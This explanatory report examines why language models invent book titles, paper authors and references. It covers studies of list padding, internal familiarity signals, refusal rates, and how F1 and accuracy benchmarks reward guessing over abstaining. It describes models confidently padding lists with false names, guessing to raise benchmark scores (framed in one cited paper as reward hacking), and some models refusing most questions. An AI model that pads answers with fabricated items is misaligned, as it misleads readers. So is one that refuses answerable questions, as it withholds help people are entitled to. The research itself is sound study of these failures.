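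Haiku's answer about Karpathy looks like an error of this kind, because it linked a deep learning researcher to a deep learning paper. The false titles attributed to Brennick might be too, if they came from the themes and settings of her real books. In that case, the model's internal state could look much the same when it produces *The Quiet Shore* as when it produces *The Salt Ledger*.

The graph for the Batkin apology explains its first word, where the model starts either to refuse or to answer. A model listing Brennick's books has to decide again before each title, including whether to stop. Lindsey and colleagues traced requests for a single paper, so their results don't show whether the "can't answer" features become active again when the model runs out of titles it remembers well.

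### Larger and newer models

Claude 3.5 Haiku is more than two years old, and the open models in these studies are small by current standards. Nguyen and colleagues found similar gains when they repeated their analysis on two models of 27 and 35 billion parameters, but these are also far from the frontier. Lindsey and colleagues conjectured that more advanced models might have better ways of tracking what they know.

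Some newer models still claim to recognise people who don't exist. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to know a specific individual for 14–20% of invented names. These results don't show whether the cause is the same as in Haiku.

Models also differ greatly in what they do when a name is unfamiliar. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested a panel of models on people of varying prominence. Some models often declined to describe little-known people, while others always produced a confident biography. In the *Geometry of Confabulation* experiments, the Llama model refused 62.9% of the questions in one set, while a Qwen model refused 1.7%. The Bielik models had a nearly perfect familiarity signal, yet they refused only twice in 2,520 answers about athletes, most of whom were obscure or invented.

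So a model can have the signal without using it to refuse. A second study, Brzezinka's *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), found that the signal was connected to refusal in Gemma-4-12B, the only one of its twelve models that refused without any intervention. Shifting the model's internal state towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about well-known people and places from 24% to 100%, and shifting it the other way lowered refusals about unknown ones from 73% to zero. The default refusal in Haiku may therefore be common among models trained to abstain and absent from others.

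Many current models also reason at length before they reply, whereas Haiku answered the prompts about Karpathy and Batson immediately. A model that reasons first can consider the ImageNet paper, try to recall who wrote it, and drop it before answering. That would work only if the model remembers who actually wrote the work, which is likely for a famous paper but much less likely for a minor novel.

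## Padding a list: models asked for the authors of 9,108 papers

A model is more likely to name the right authors for a famous work than for an obscure one. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *Dreaming Up Authors*. They gave three models the titles and years of scientific papers and asked who wrote them. Each paper has a complete published author list, so the researchers could count the false names in each reply and the real names missing from it.

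### The papers and the score

The researchers began with ten million random records from a large catalogue of scholarly publications and kept 1.92 million English-language papers published no later than 2019. They then sampled papers from eight fields, including medicine, physics and mathematics, and thirteen citation bands. The bands roughly double in width, from 0–2, 3–4 and 5–8 citations up to more than 4,096. The researchers aimed for 100 papers per field in each band, but so few papers have thousands of citations that the sample came to 9,108.

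Zhong and colleagues used citation counts to estimate how often a model's training text mentions a paper, because most AI companies don't disclose this. To check the estimate, they searched the training text of an open model, OLMo 2, for each paper's title together with its first author. Papers with at most two citations appeared 0.02 times on average, and those in the most-cited band appeared 661 times. Citations and mentions match only loosely, since half the papers in the top band appeared fewer than five times. However, the search missed titles with slightly different formatting, so some of these counts may be too low.

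The three models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all of which now have successors. The prompt gave six worked examples and told the model to return only a comma-separated list of names. A name counted as correct if the surname and first initial matched. A false name could be made up or belong to a real researcher uninvolved in the paper.

The main score treats false and missing names alike:

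error = (false + missing) / (correct + false + missing)

If a paper has four authors and the model gives four names, two of them correct, then two names are false and two are missing, so the error is 4/6, or 67%. Precision, recall and F1 would all be 50%, so this score makes the same answer look worse than F1 does.

### Famous papers and all the others

For papers with at most two citations, the error exceeded 98% for all three models, even DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering. The error fell as citations rose, reaching 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the most-cited band.

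Only 178 of the 1.92 million papers are in the most-cited band. About 37% have at most two citations, and 79% have fewer than 33. Even for papers with 129 to 256 citations, which are among the most-cited 5% and may be well known to specialists, about 86% of the names the models gave were false.

In every field, every model made fewer errors on papers with more citations. When the researchers controlled for field, year, title length and number of authors, each doubling of citations cut the odds of error by about a third. Long author lists were not the main difficulty. Medical papers in the sample had more authors than materials science papers (5.0 versus 4.2), yet GPT-4o's error was lower for medicine (91% versus 97%).

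### More names than authors

When the models couldn't recall a paper's authors, they usually guessed several names instead of one. For papers with a single author, the models gave 2.5 names on average, of which 2.3 were false.

| Authors on the paper | False names | Correct names | All names given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| 2–3 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 3.4 |
| 4–5 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| 6–10 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 6.5 |
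| 11 or more | 7.0 | 3.0 | 10.0 |

The models seem to have filled each list to about the number of authors such a paper usually has. For single-author papers, they gave an average of 3.1 names in medicine, where teams are normal, and 2.1 in mathematics, where many people publish alone. The six worked examples may have encouraged longer lists, since they averaged nearly five authors, though two had only one.

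A bibliography could be padded in the same way. If novelists like Oda Brennick typically publish about eight books, a model might list eight titles for her when it remembers only three or four. The length of the list would then reflect how many books such novelists usually publish far more than how many the model remembers.

Users can also cause padding by asking for a fixed number of items. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, asked nine open models for 5, 10 or 15 references on each of 50 topics in computer science, 108,000 references in all. One Qwen model got 55% of the titles right when asked for five references and 34% when asked for fifteen. That is about 2.8 correct titles in the short list and 5.2 in the long one, so the ten extra references added fewer than three correct titles and more than seven wrong ones.

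### Later names are worse

The names at the end of a list were less reliable than those at the start. The first name GPT-4o listed was false 34% of the time, and the tenth was false 76% of the time. For the other two models, the error rate rose from between 20% and 25% to about 56%.

These figures cover only replies with at least one correct author, which makes them more relevant to Brennick, whose works the model partly knows. But the restriction also makes accuracy for the first position look better, because a reply with a single name is included only if that name is right. Author lists also have a conventional order, and other papers often shorten them to the first author and "et al.", so the first name appears in a model's training data far more often than the tenth. GPT-4o missed the true first author in 42% of these replies and the true tenth author in 71%.

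A list of references has no such order, but Chen and colleagues still found a decline in accuracy. The error rate was noticeably lower for the first two references, jumped at the third, and then levelled off. So a reader has some reason to trust the first two titles more, but the order is little help in judging the rest.

One possible cause is that each error makes the next one more likely. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, using biographies written by GPT-4o. About 94.5% of the facts were right in 100-word biographies and 90.5% in 500-word ones. The researchers then put false details into the opening sentence and had the model continue. The later sentences were about as accurate as before (91.2% against 90.8%). The researchers concluded that long answers get worse mainly because the model runs out of its most reliable knowledge.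 If the same is true of lists, a model that stops early mostly leaves out the items most likely to be wrong.

### Picking the authors from four lists

GPT-4o could often recognise author lists that it could not produce. Zhong and colleagues made the 9,108 questions multiple-choice, each with the real author list and three false lists of the same length. They adjusted the scores so that guessing would give 0% and a perfect result 100%.

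In the original version, the false lists consisted of random names from the same field. A model might pass that test by recognising a single name, or because the names of real colleagues look more plausible together than random ones. The researchers therefore made two harder versions. In one, each false list was the real list with one name replaced by another from the same field. In the other, it kept the real first author and replaced one of the others with somebody who had worked with that first author on another paper. (If the paper had only one author, the three false answers were three of that person's collaborators.)

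| Citations | Produced the authors (100% minus error) | Picked them: random names | Picked them: one name from the field replaced | Picked them: one collaborator swapped in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 0.9% | 78.9% | 78.2% | 52.8% |
| 65–128 | 5.7% | 96.7% | 91.5% | 72.7% |
| 1,025–2,048 | 27.1% | 98.2% | 94.0% | 86.8% |
| More than 4,096 | 64.5% | 100% | 93.4% | 94.5% |

Replacing one name with another from the field had little effect for the least-cited papers, but using a collaborator's name had a large effect, which suggests that part of the original result came from easy clues. GPT-4o still picked the right list for 77% of the papers on which its open answer had an error above 50%.

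The harder versions may also contain a clue to the answer. If the three false lists each replace a different name, every real author appears in at least three of the four options. A model could then find the real list by comparing the options, without knowing anything about the paper. The 52.8% may therefore still be too high, although this method can't work for papers with a single author.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models failed mainly because they had trouble retrieving names, and less because they had never learned them. That agrees with tests by Calderon and colleagues, in which models failed to recall many facts they had stored. But a user who asks for Brennick's works doesn't supply any options to choose from. A model that checks its own titles also has a harder task than GPT-4o did, because it has to judge each title without knowing whether any of them is correct.

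### Reading a paper's prominence inside the model

The researchers could not inspect the three main models, so they put the same questions to two open ones, Qwen3-32B and Mistral Small 3.2. They recorded each model's internal state at the end of the question, before it had produced any names, and fitted a simple formula (a *probe*) to predict the paper's citation count from that state. The probe explained about 60% of the variation in citations on a logarithmic scale, compared with 13% for a formula that used only the wording of the title. The models' internal states therefore contain information about how prominent the particular paper is, beyond what its topic suggests.

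Predicted prominence is a poor basis for deciding whether to answer. When the researchers sorted the papers by it, Qwen's error was 99% for the lowest tenth and still 84% for the highest. If the model answered only about papers in the highest tenth, most of its lists would still be wrong.

To test whether the internal state affects the answers, the researchers took 50 papers that each model normally got right and shifted the model's state away from the pattern typical of correct answers. Qwen's error rose from 10% to 70%, while random shifts of the same size raised it to between 30% and 48%. Shifting the state toward the correct-answer pattern did not help the models with papers they had got wrong.

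The researchers also found a moderate signal of whether each name was correct. Given one correct name and one false one, a probe that read the model's state at each name it produced could tell them apart about 81% of the time. This would not produce a usable list, however, because only 1,286 of Qwen's 48,012 names were correct. A filter that performed about as well as a simple classifier did, keeping 76% of the correct names and 24% of the false ones, would leave a list in which only 8% of the names were correct. The same filter would be much more useful for an author whose works the model half remembers.

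### If the models had been free to decline

The instructions did not allow "I don't know" as an answer, so a model with no idea who wrote a paper had to guess in order to follow them. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their figures may therefore overstate how often an ordinary assistant would volunteer false authors. They respond that false names follow the same trend when counted separately from missing ones. But those names came from the same forced answers, so counting them separately doesn't remove the problem.

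Other experiments suggest that letting models decline to answer makes a large difference. *KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests what models know about people, places and other subjects, let them abstain, and GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions. Two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each described the subject correctly in 38.8% of cases, but Llama abstained more and hallucinated in 30% of its answers, compared with 59% for Gemma. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) also found that letting models abstain reduced made-up citations in every condition it tested.

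The models had to answer, so the 98% error is not a good estimate for a chatbot that can decline. The requirement to answer explains the padding less well, because the prompt did not say how many names to give. For a single-author paper, a model could have followed the instructions with one guess, but the models gave two and a half names on average.

Models can be forced to answer in much the same way outside experiments, for example when someone asks for exactly fifteen summer books or a program accepts only a list in a fixed format.

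### From titles to authors and back

A request for a bibliography runs the other way, from an author to titles, which is probably the harder direction for a model to recall. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, reasoning cut GPT-5's disadvantage on reversed questions from 9 percentage points to 2.

Titles seem easier for models to reproduce than author lists. When Chen and colleagues asked for five references, a Mistral model gave the right title 53% of the time and the right authors 15%, and all nine models got titles right more often than authors. Part of the reason is probably that an author list contains several names, any of which can be wrong.

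Signs of error inside a model may not carry over from authors to titles either. In one Qwen model, a probe trained to detect false authors did little better than chance on false titles. The signs for authors and titles overlapped more in a Mistral model.

In *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025), Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of twenty computer science topics and checked all 100 by hand. Niimi's longer analysis of these records, *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), reports that 15 were entirely correct, 68 were real papers with some wrong details, and 17 did not exist. The prompt told the model to leave a field blank if it was unsure, but this did not prevent most of the errors.

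So 83 of the 100 titles were real, far more than one might expect from the author lists. But GPT-4.1 was free to pick which papers to name, and it named famous ones. Their median citation count was 818, compared with 7 for the 1.92 million papers that Zhong and colleagues collected. A model asked for everything Brennick wrote has to name her lesser-known books too, unless it gives a partial list.

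Niimi also found a strong positive correlation between a paper's citations and the accuracy of its record. Above roughly 1,000 citations, many records were almost word for word. Titles and first authors became reliable at lower citation counts than co-authors and journals did. The exact threshold deserves little weight, since it comes from one model and 100 records, and the records of some papers well above it still had errors. One record listed the same authors as a very famous paper on generative adversarial networks, a method for producing images, but gave the title "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", which doesn't exist. The lead author had written two papers with nearly identical titles, and the model seems to have merged them with the title of a survey. A model could make the same kind of error with an author whose books have similar titles, even if it had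 read about every one of them many times.

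## How scoring rewards or punishes guessed items

A model that half remembers an author's works has to decide which doubtful titles to include, and the right decision depends on the consequences of listing a false one. A reader may waste an hour looking for a book that doesn't exist. On a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that researchers use to compare models, the scoring rule determines the penalty. Developers use benchmark scores to choose between models and training methods, so if guessing raises the score, they may end up with models that guess.

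### How ListQA grades a list

ListQA, the benchmark of list questions by Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, uses F1 as its main score. Software matches each listed item to its closest counterpart in the reference answer by the words they share. A language model then grades the item by meaning, so "NE Patriots" can count as "New England Patriots". To check the method, people graded 3,313 items by hand, and their F1 scores agreed closely with the automatic ones (a correlation of 0.965).

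Four films won the Silwerskerm Award for best feature film between 2017 and 2022. Asked to list them, a model named three and added *Wonderlus*, which was nominated but didn't win. Its precision and recall were both 3/4, so its F1 was 75%. If it had stopped after the three winners, its F1 would have been 86%, and a correct fourth film would have raised it to 100%. By guessing, the model risked 11 points to gain 14. If it was certain of the other three, guessing raised its expected F1 as long as the guess had more than a 43% chance of being right.

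### Scores with and without help

GPT-5.4 had the highest F1 of the models that answered without extended reasoning, at 36.5%. It scored 44.5% on questions that ask for a plain list, as a request for a bibliography does, and 24.9% on questions that also ask for details about each item. These models were current in spring 2026, and their successors would probably score higher.

| Model | Answering directly | With extended reasoning | With the source page |
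|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 36.5% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.6% | 37.9% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.0% | 36.2% | 75.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 16.0% | 18.7% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 60.7% | – |

Extended reasoning raised F1 by 2.7 to 9.2 points in the eight models tested both with and without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, about four points above Gemini 3 Flash and far above the rest. Neither Gemini model can run without reasoning, so it is unclear how much of their lead comes from reasoning rather than greater knowledge. Claude Opus 4.6 had a small reasoning budget and might have gained more from a larger one.

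Giving the models the Wikipedia page that held the answer helped much more, adding 34 to 65 points. It also moved Gemma 4 31B ahead of GPT-5.4 mini, which had scored much higher when both answered from memory.

Every model did better on questions about permanently settled facts than on questions limited to certain years, which suggests that an author's older books are easier to recall than recent ones. Longer lists lowered scores only slightly, typically by one to three points when the answer had four or more items rather than three.

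### Which titles F1 rewards

Suppose an author wrote N books and a model lists k titles, c of them correct. Precision is c/k and recall is c/N, and their harmonic mean simplifies to 2c/(k + N). Since the expected number of correct titles is the sum of their probabilities,

expected F1 = 2 × (sum of the probabilities) / (k + N)

Adding a title with probability p adds 2p to the top of this fraction and 1 to the bottom. This raises the fraction only if 2p is greater than its current value, so a title is worth adding when its probability is more than half the list's current F1. The best list therefore includes every title whose probability is more than half the best attainable F1.

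Oda Brennick, the invented novelist, wrote eight books, so N is 8. With the probabilities assumed earlier, her list works out as follows.

| Titles listed | Last title added | Its probability | Expected F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *The Salt Ledger* | 0.97 | 0.22 |
| 2 | *Winter Tenants* | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| 3 | *A House at Low Water* | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 4 | *The Ropewalk* | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 5 | *Nine Evenings* | 0.45 | **0.60** |
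| 6 | *The Harbour Light* | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 7 | *Letters from the Coast* | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| 8 | *The Quiet Shore* | 0.10 | 0.56 |

The best list has five titles and an expected F1 of 0.603, slightly above the 0.596 for six. The confidence threshold is half of 0.603, or about 0.30. The list includes *Nine Evenings* even though it is probably not hers.

F1 also does little to discourage padding. The full list of eight titles scores 0.56, only 0.04 below the best score. The three-title list scores 0.50, although the full list contains about 3.5 false titles on average and the three-title list only 0.2. A developer who used F1 to choose between a model that gave the full list and one that gave three titles would therefore choose the model that padded.

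Because F1 can't exceed 1, the threshold can't exceed 50%, and it falls as the model's knowledge gets worse. If every candidate title had a 5% chance of being right, half the F1 would stay below 5% however long the list became, so each further guess would raise the expected score. F1 therefore encourages the most guessing about the authors a model knows least.

The calculation assumes the model knows how many books Brennick wrote. If it doesn't, it has to average over the possible numbers, which can shift the threshold. ListQA's prompt narrows the range by stating that every answer has three to ten items.

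### Short lists, refusals and hedges in ListQA

A refusal gets an F1 of zero, the same as a list in which every item is false. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran acknowledge that their benchmark does not reward models for recognising the limits of their knowledge.

Their separate formatting score also penalizes short lists, because it is zero for any list with fewer than three items. One question asks which works performed by Dua Lipa were nominated for a choreography award, and in which years. A model gave two of the four correct answers and no wrong ones, and got an F1 of 67% but a format score of zero. The minimum stops models from earning a high format score with trivially short lists, but it also penalizes a model that stopped because it knew only two answers.

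Expressing doubt about an item does not change the F1 score. The grading instructions allow hedging, so a hedged item is marked correct or wrong just as an unhedged one would be. A model that called *The Quiet Shore* a guess would lose as much as one that stated it outright. The sentence "She wrote others that I can't name reliably" would earn nothing, because the grader ignores text outside the list. The prompt also includes an instruction not to add unrequested information.

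### Three wrong dissertations

ListQA is one of many benchmarks that reward guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that most benchmarks do so, and that this is a main reason why models still hallucinate. A revised version with new experiments appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

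For the 2025 paper, the researchers asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, a request much like one for a bibliography. None of the chatbots searched the web.

| Source | Title | University and year |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | *Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning* | Carnegie Mellon, 2002 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | *Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning* | Harvard, 2005 |
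| Llama 4 Scout | *Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games* | MIT, 2007 |
| The real dissertation | *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning* | Carnegie Mellon, 2001 |

All three models got Kalai's field right, and ChatGPT also got the university right and missed the year by one. They knew enough about him to make up a believable title.

### Facts that appear once in the training text

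The first half of the argument concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues compare producing a true statement with judging whether a given statement is true. Any language model can serve as a crude judge if we count a statement as true when the model assigns it a high enough probability. The researchers prove that a calibrated model's error rate when producing statements is at least roughly twice its error rate when judging a mix of half true statements and half random false ones. A model that can't tell *The Quiet Shore* from Brennick's real titles therefore can't reliably avoid producing it.

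Facts that follow no pattern are especially hard to judge. Birthdays are the standard example. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts.

The reason is that many facts mentioned only once in the training text are a sign of many more that it never mentions, and the model has to guess those. Similarly, a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once can expect that there are many more she hasn't seen. The mathematician Alan Turing used this idea to estimate that the chance of the next sighting being a new species is roughly the share of sightings that are of species seen only once. The theorem holds even if the model remembers every fact it saw once.

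The rule applies to a simplified setting and to models before further training. A model could avoid every such error by always answering "I don't know", but it would then predict text poorly. Later training can teach it to abstain when it is unsure, so the researchers do not consider hallucination inevitable.

Kalai and colleagues point out that this explanation fits books and articles badly. Websites, CVs and reference lists usually mention a published work several times, so few titles should appear only once, yet models are known for hallucinating references. The researchers suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database, which agrees with the recall failures that Calderon and colleagues found.

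But obscure works may be rarer in training text than the researchers suppose. Zhong and colleagues found hardly any mentions of the least-cited papers in the training text they searched. Even if the search missed some mentions, many of these papers were probably never in a model's training text, so the argument about missing facts could apply to them after all. It might also apply to Brennick's least-read novel.

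### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

According to the second half of the argument, later training doesn't remove the problem because most benchmarks report accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. As OpenAI notes, a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, while abstaining always scores zero.

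OpenAI's researchers found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale to grade replies to real user requests. Its grading instructions suggest a 5 or 6 for a fair answer that contains hallucinations and a 3 or 4 for one that doesn't help the user. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer even on WildBench.

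Kalai and colleagues tested two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. The results show how much an accuracy score can leave out.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. If each right answer gained a point and each wrong answer lost one, o4-mini would score −56 points per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini −5. The researchers then told both models that there was no penalty and that they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini, so its lower accuracy had come from caution rather than from knowing less.

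### A penalty for each error

To remove the incentive to guess, OpenAI's researchers propose choosing a confidence threshold t and stating it in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A model that wants the highest score should therefore answer when it is more than t confident and otherwise abstain. With t = 0.5, an error costs 1 point, with t = 0.75 it costs 3, and with t = 0.9 it costs 9. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its own formula gives 3, the figure used in *Nature*.)

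Some school and university entrance exams have long deducted points for wrong answers, and students adjust how much they guess. The proposal's new elements are telling the model the penalty and building such penalties into the main benchmarks, since separate hallucination tests have little influence when most other tests reward guessing.

The rule is for questions with a single answer, and the researchers do not apply it to each title in a list. Doing so is a natural extension because the expected score of a list is then the sum of the expected scores of its titles. With t = 0.75, *The Salt Ledger* has an expected score of 0.97 − 3 × 0.03 = 0.88 points, *Winter Tenants* 0.80 and *A House at Low Water* 0.40. *The Ropewalk*, at 70%, is just below the threshold and would lower the total by 0.20. The best list therefore has three titles and an expected score of 2.08, while listing all eight would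 give an expected score of about −6.1.

| Threshold t | Cost of a false title | Titles worth listing | Expected score of that list | Expected score of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 4.47 | 4.47 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 2.94 | 0.94 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 3 | 2.08 | −6.12 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2 | 1.20 | −27.30 |

F1 has a threshold of about 0.30 in this example, which is equivalent to deducting 0.43 points for each false title. That is closer to no penalty than to a penalty of 1.

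In a brief discussion of longer answers, such as biographies, OpenAI's researchers say their framework can count an answer with one or more falsehoods as a single error, though they add that it would be natural to consider how many errors it contains. Scoring Brennick's list as a single answer would always favor naming just one book, because each extra title would add risk without any possible gain. If the titles are independent, a list of the top three has a 78% chance of being entirely correct and an expected score of 0.13 when t is 0.75, while a list with only *The Salt Ledger* has an expected score of 0.88. Scoring each title separately avoids this problem.

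The *Nature* version also states a second form of the rule, which gives t points for abstaining and none for an error. Both forms lead to the same decisions on a single question. The second is harder to apply to lists, because a model can leave out any number of titles and it is unclear how many omissions should earn points.

Even with a penalty for each title, someone has to choose t. Kalai and colleagues observe that the harm from an error depends on the situation, and that a made-up expansion of an acronym matters less than a mistake about how much weight an elevator can carry. A reader looking for a novel to take on a train loses little if *The Ropewalk* is by someone else. A librarian compiling a catalogue might lose more from a false entry, but would also want possible titles to check. The rule penalizes a false title equally whether the model presents it as certain or marks it as doubtful.

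### Telling models what an error costs

For the *Nature* version, the researchers tested whether a change in scoring would favour a more careful method. They used SimpleQA and four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer. Otherwise, it abstained.

This check reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy because it discarded some right answers. The researchers then repeated the test and stated the scoring rule in each question. They worded the rule as partial credit for abstaining and converted the results into scores with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points. The table shows average scores per question, where 1 is perfect.

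| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | The same, with the check | Penalty of 1, rule stated | The same, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A developer would reject the check for all four models if they looked only at accuracy, but adopt it for all four if they used the stated penalty. The check also helped at the other penalties when the rule was stated. At a penalty of zero, abstaining is pointless, so the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead.

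Stating the rule helped even without the check. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the question did not mention the penalty and 0.18 when it did. Models generally abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to abstain on every question. A model that overestimates its chance of being right can still answer too often even when it is told the penalty.

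### Weak points in the argument

The experiments show which scoring rules would favour a careful method, but they do not show that existing benchmarks caused models to guess. That depends on how developers use the scores to choose models and set training rewards. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though the model's caution lowered its accuracy on SimpleQA, which suggests that the company doesn't judge models on accuracy alone.

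A stated threshold also makes a test less realistic because, as Kalai and colleagues concede, users rarely specify one. Someone who types "list her works" doesn't say how harmful a false title would be, so the model has to infer it. A model could learn to abstain well when a prompt mentions penalties and still guess in ordinary conversation. The experiments did not test for this.

The researchers acknowledge that sorting answers into correct, wrong and abstaining is another simplification. It leaves no place for an answer such as "I would guess *The Ropewalk*". This is a serious gap for a bibliography, because a partial list with confidence marks consists largely of such answers.

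### Current scores when errors cost points

At least one prominent benchmark now penalises errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Each has one short answer. The models can't search, and the prompt tells them that it is better to admit not knowing than to give a wrong answer. The score is

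100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions

so an error costs as much as a correct answer earns. This matches a threshold of 0.5, although the prompt does not state the penalty.

When the benchmark came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. GPT-5 had more correct answers than Claude (39% against 36%), but when it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 81% of the time instead of abstaining or answering in part. A model that abstained on every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues see this as a limitation and suggest that a later version could deduct only half a point for an error. By the formula above, guessing would then be worthwhile when the chance of being right is above one in three, which is close to the threshold for F1 in Brennick's case.

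Scores have since risen sharply. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version that omits questions that had become too easy, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67 at its highest setting. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, which implies that it gets about 12% wrong and abstains or answers only in part on the remaining 9%. So even the leading model answers wrongly more often than it abstains or answers in part. If the benchmark deducted 9 points for each error instead of 1, the same answers would score about −29, worse than abstaining on everything.

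Two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, are far more cautious, giving wrong answers in only 4% of the cases where they fail to answer correctly. With so few errors, their lower overall scores must come from fewer correct answers, so they must know less or hold back more than Fable does. A tiny model, LFM3-1.7B, has the next lowest rate, at 8%. A low rate of wrong answers therefore doesn't indicate wide knowledge, and a user who wants most of Brennick's books needs a model with both.

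One general ranking of models has also begun to penalize errors. Version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis's overall index gives AA-Omniscience a weight of 15%, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding wrong answers, according to the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka. This is a small step towards what Kalai and his co-authors proposed, though accuracy still counts for twice as much.

Like ListQA, AA-Omniscience doesn't reward marked guesses. One of its grading examples is a question about who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy. In the sample reply, the model says it doesn't know but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, yet the reply counts as not attempted and scores zero. The scoring doesn't penalize a model for adding such a guess, but it gives the model no reason to add one, even if a reader might find it useful.

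## Estimating confidence title by title

The calculations for Oda Brennick's list assumed a reliable probability for every candidate title, such as 0.97 for *The Salt Ledger* and 0.10 for *The Quiet Shore*. A model doesn't supply these numbers when it writes a list. Researchers have tried to get them by asking the model how sure it is, repeating questions and comparing the answers, and measuring the model's internal state.

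### Asking again who wrote it

Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, tested whether a model could detect its own invented references without a search engine. They picked 200 computer science topics at random and asked each of six models for five existing works on each topic, which gave 1,000 titles per model. They counted a title as invented if a Bing search for its exact wording found nothing. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with Bing on at least 99.

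The researchers then put two kinds of question to the model that had produced the title. For the *direct query*, they asked whether the work exists, ten times in each of three wordings, and used the share of "yes" answers as a score. For the *indirect query*, they asked who wrote the work, three times in separate sessions, and had the same model estimate how much the author lists overlapped. The idea comes from police interviews, in which detectives question witnesses separately and ask what the suspect was holding, not whether it was a gun. A model that remembers a work should name the same authors every time, but if it made up the title, it has to make up the authors too, and they will probably differ between sessions.

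| Model | Invented titles | Better kind of query |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 46.8% | About equal |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 59.6% | Indirect |
| Llama 2 70B | 66.2% | Indirect |
| Llama 2 7B | 68.3% | Direct |
| GPT-3 | 73.6% | Indirect |
| Llama 2 13B | 76.7% | Direct |

For a random pair of GPT-4 titles, one real and one invented, the indirect query scored the real title higher about 88% of the time, and the plainest direct query did so 89% of the time. Combining both kinds of query worked best for every model, but no method worked well for GPT-3 or the two smaller Llama models.

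Agrawal and colleagues also examined random samples of 30 titles. Of 30 titles GPT-4 invented, 26 had an author overlap score of zero. Of 30 real ones, 19 had a perfect score and two had zero. ChatGPT did worse, scoring zero on eight of 30 real titles. A filter based on this score would have removed those eight works because the model couldn't name their authors consistently.

Invented titles that resembled real ones sometimes passed. GPT-4 made up *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and all three times credited it to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote *Introduction to Operations Research*. An invented title that blends two of Brennick's real ones could pass in the same way. Direct queries tended to fail on titles that sound plausible, such as a survey of a well-known topic.

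For a bibliography, the answers to the indirect query have to name the author in the request as well as agree with each other. A model asked who wrote the ImageNet paper might give the same correct names every time, and that consistency alone would not show that Karpathy wasn't one of them. The query otherwise suits bibliographies well because it goes from a work to its author, which is probably the easier direction for a model to recall. The experiment did not test this, since it started from topics instead of authors.

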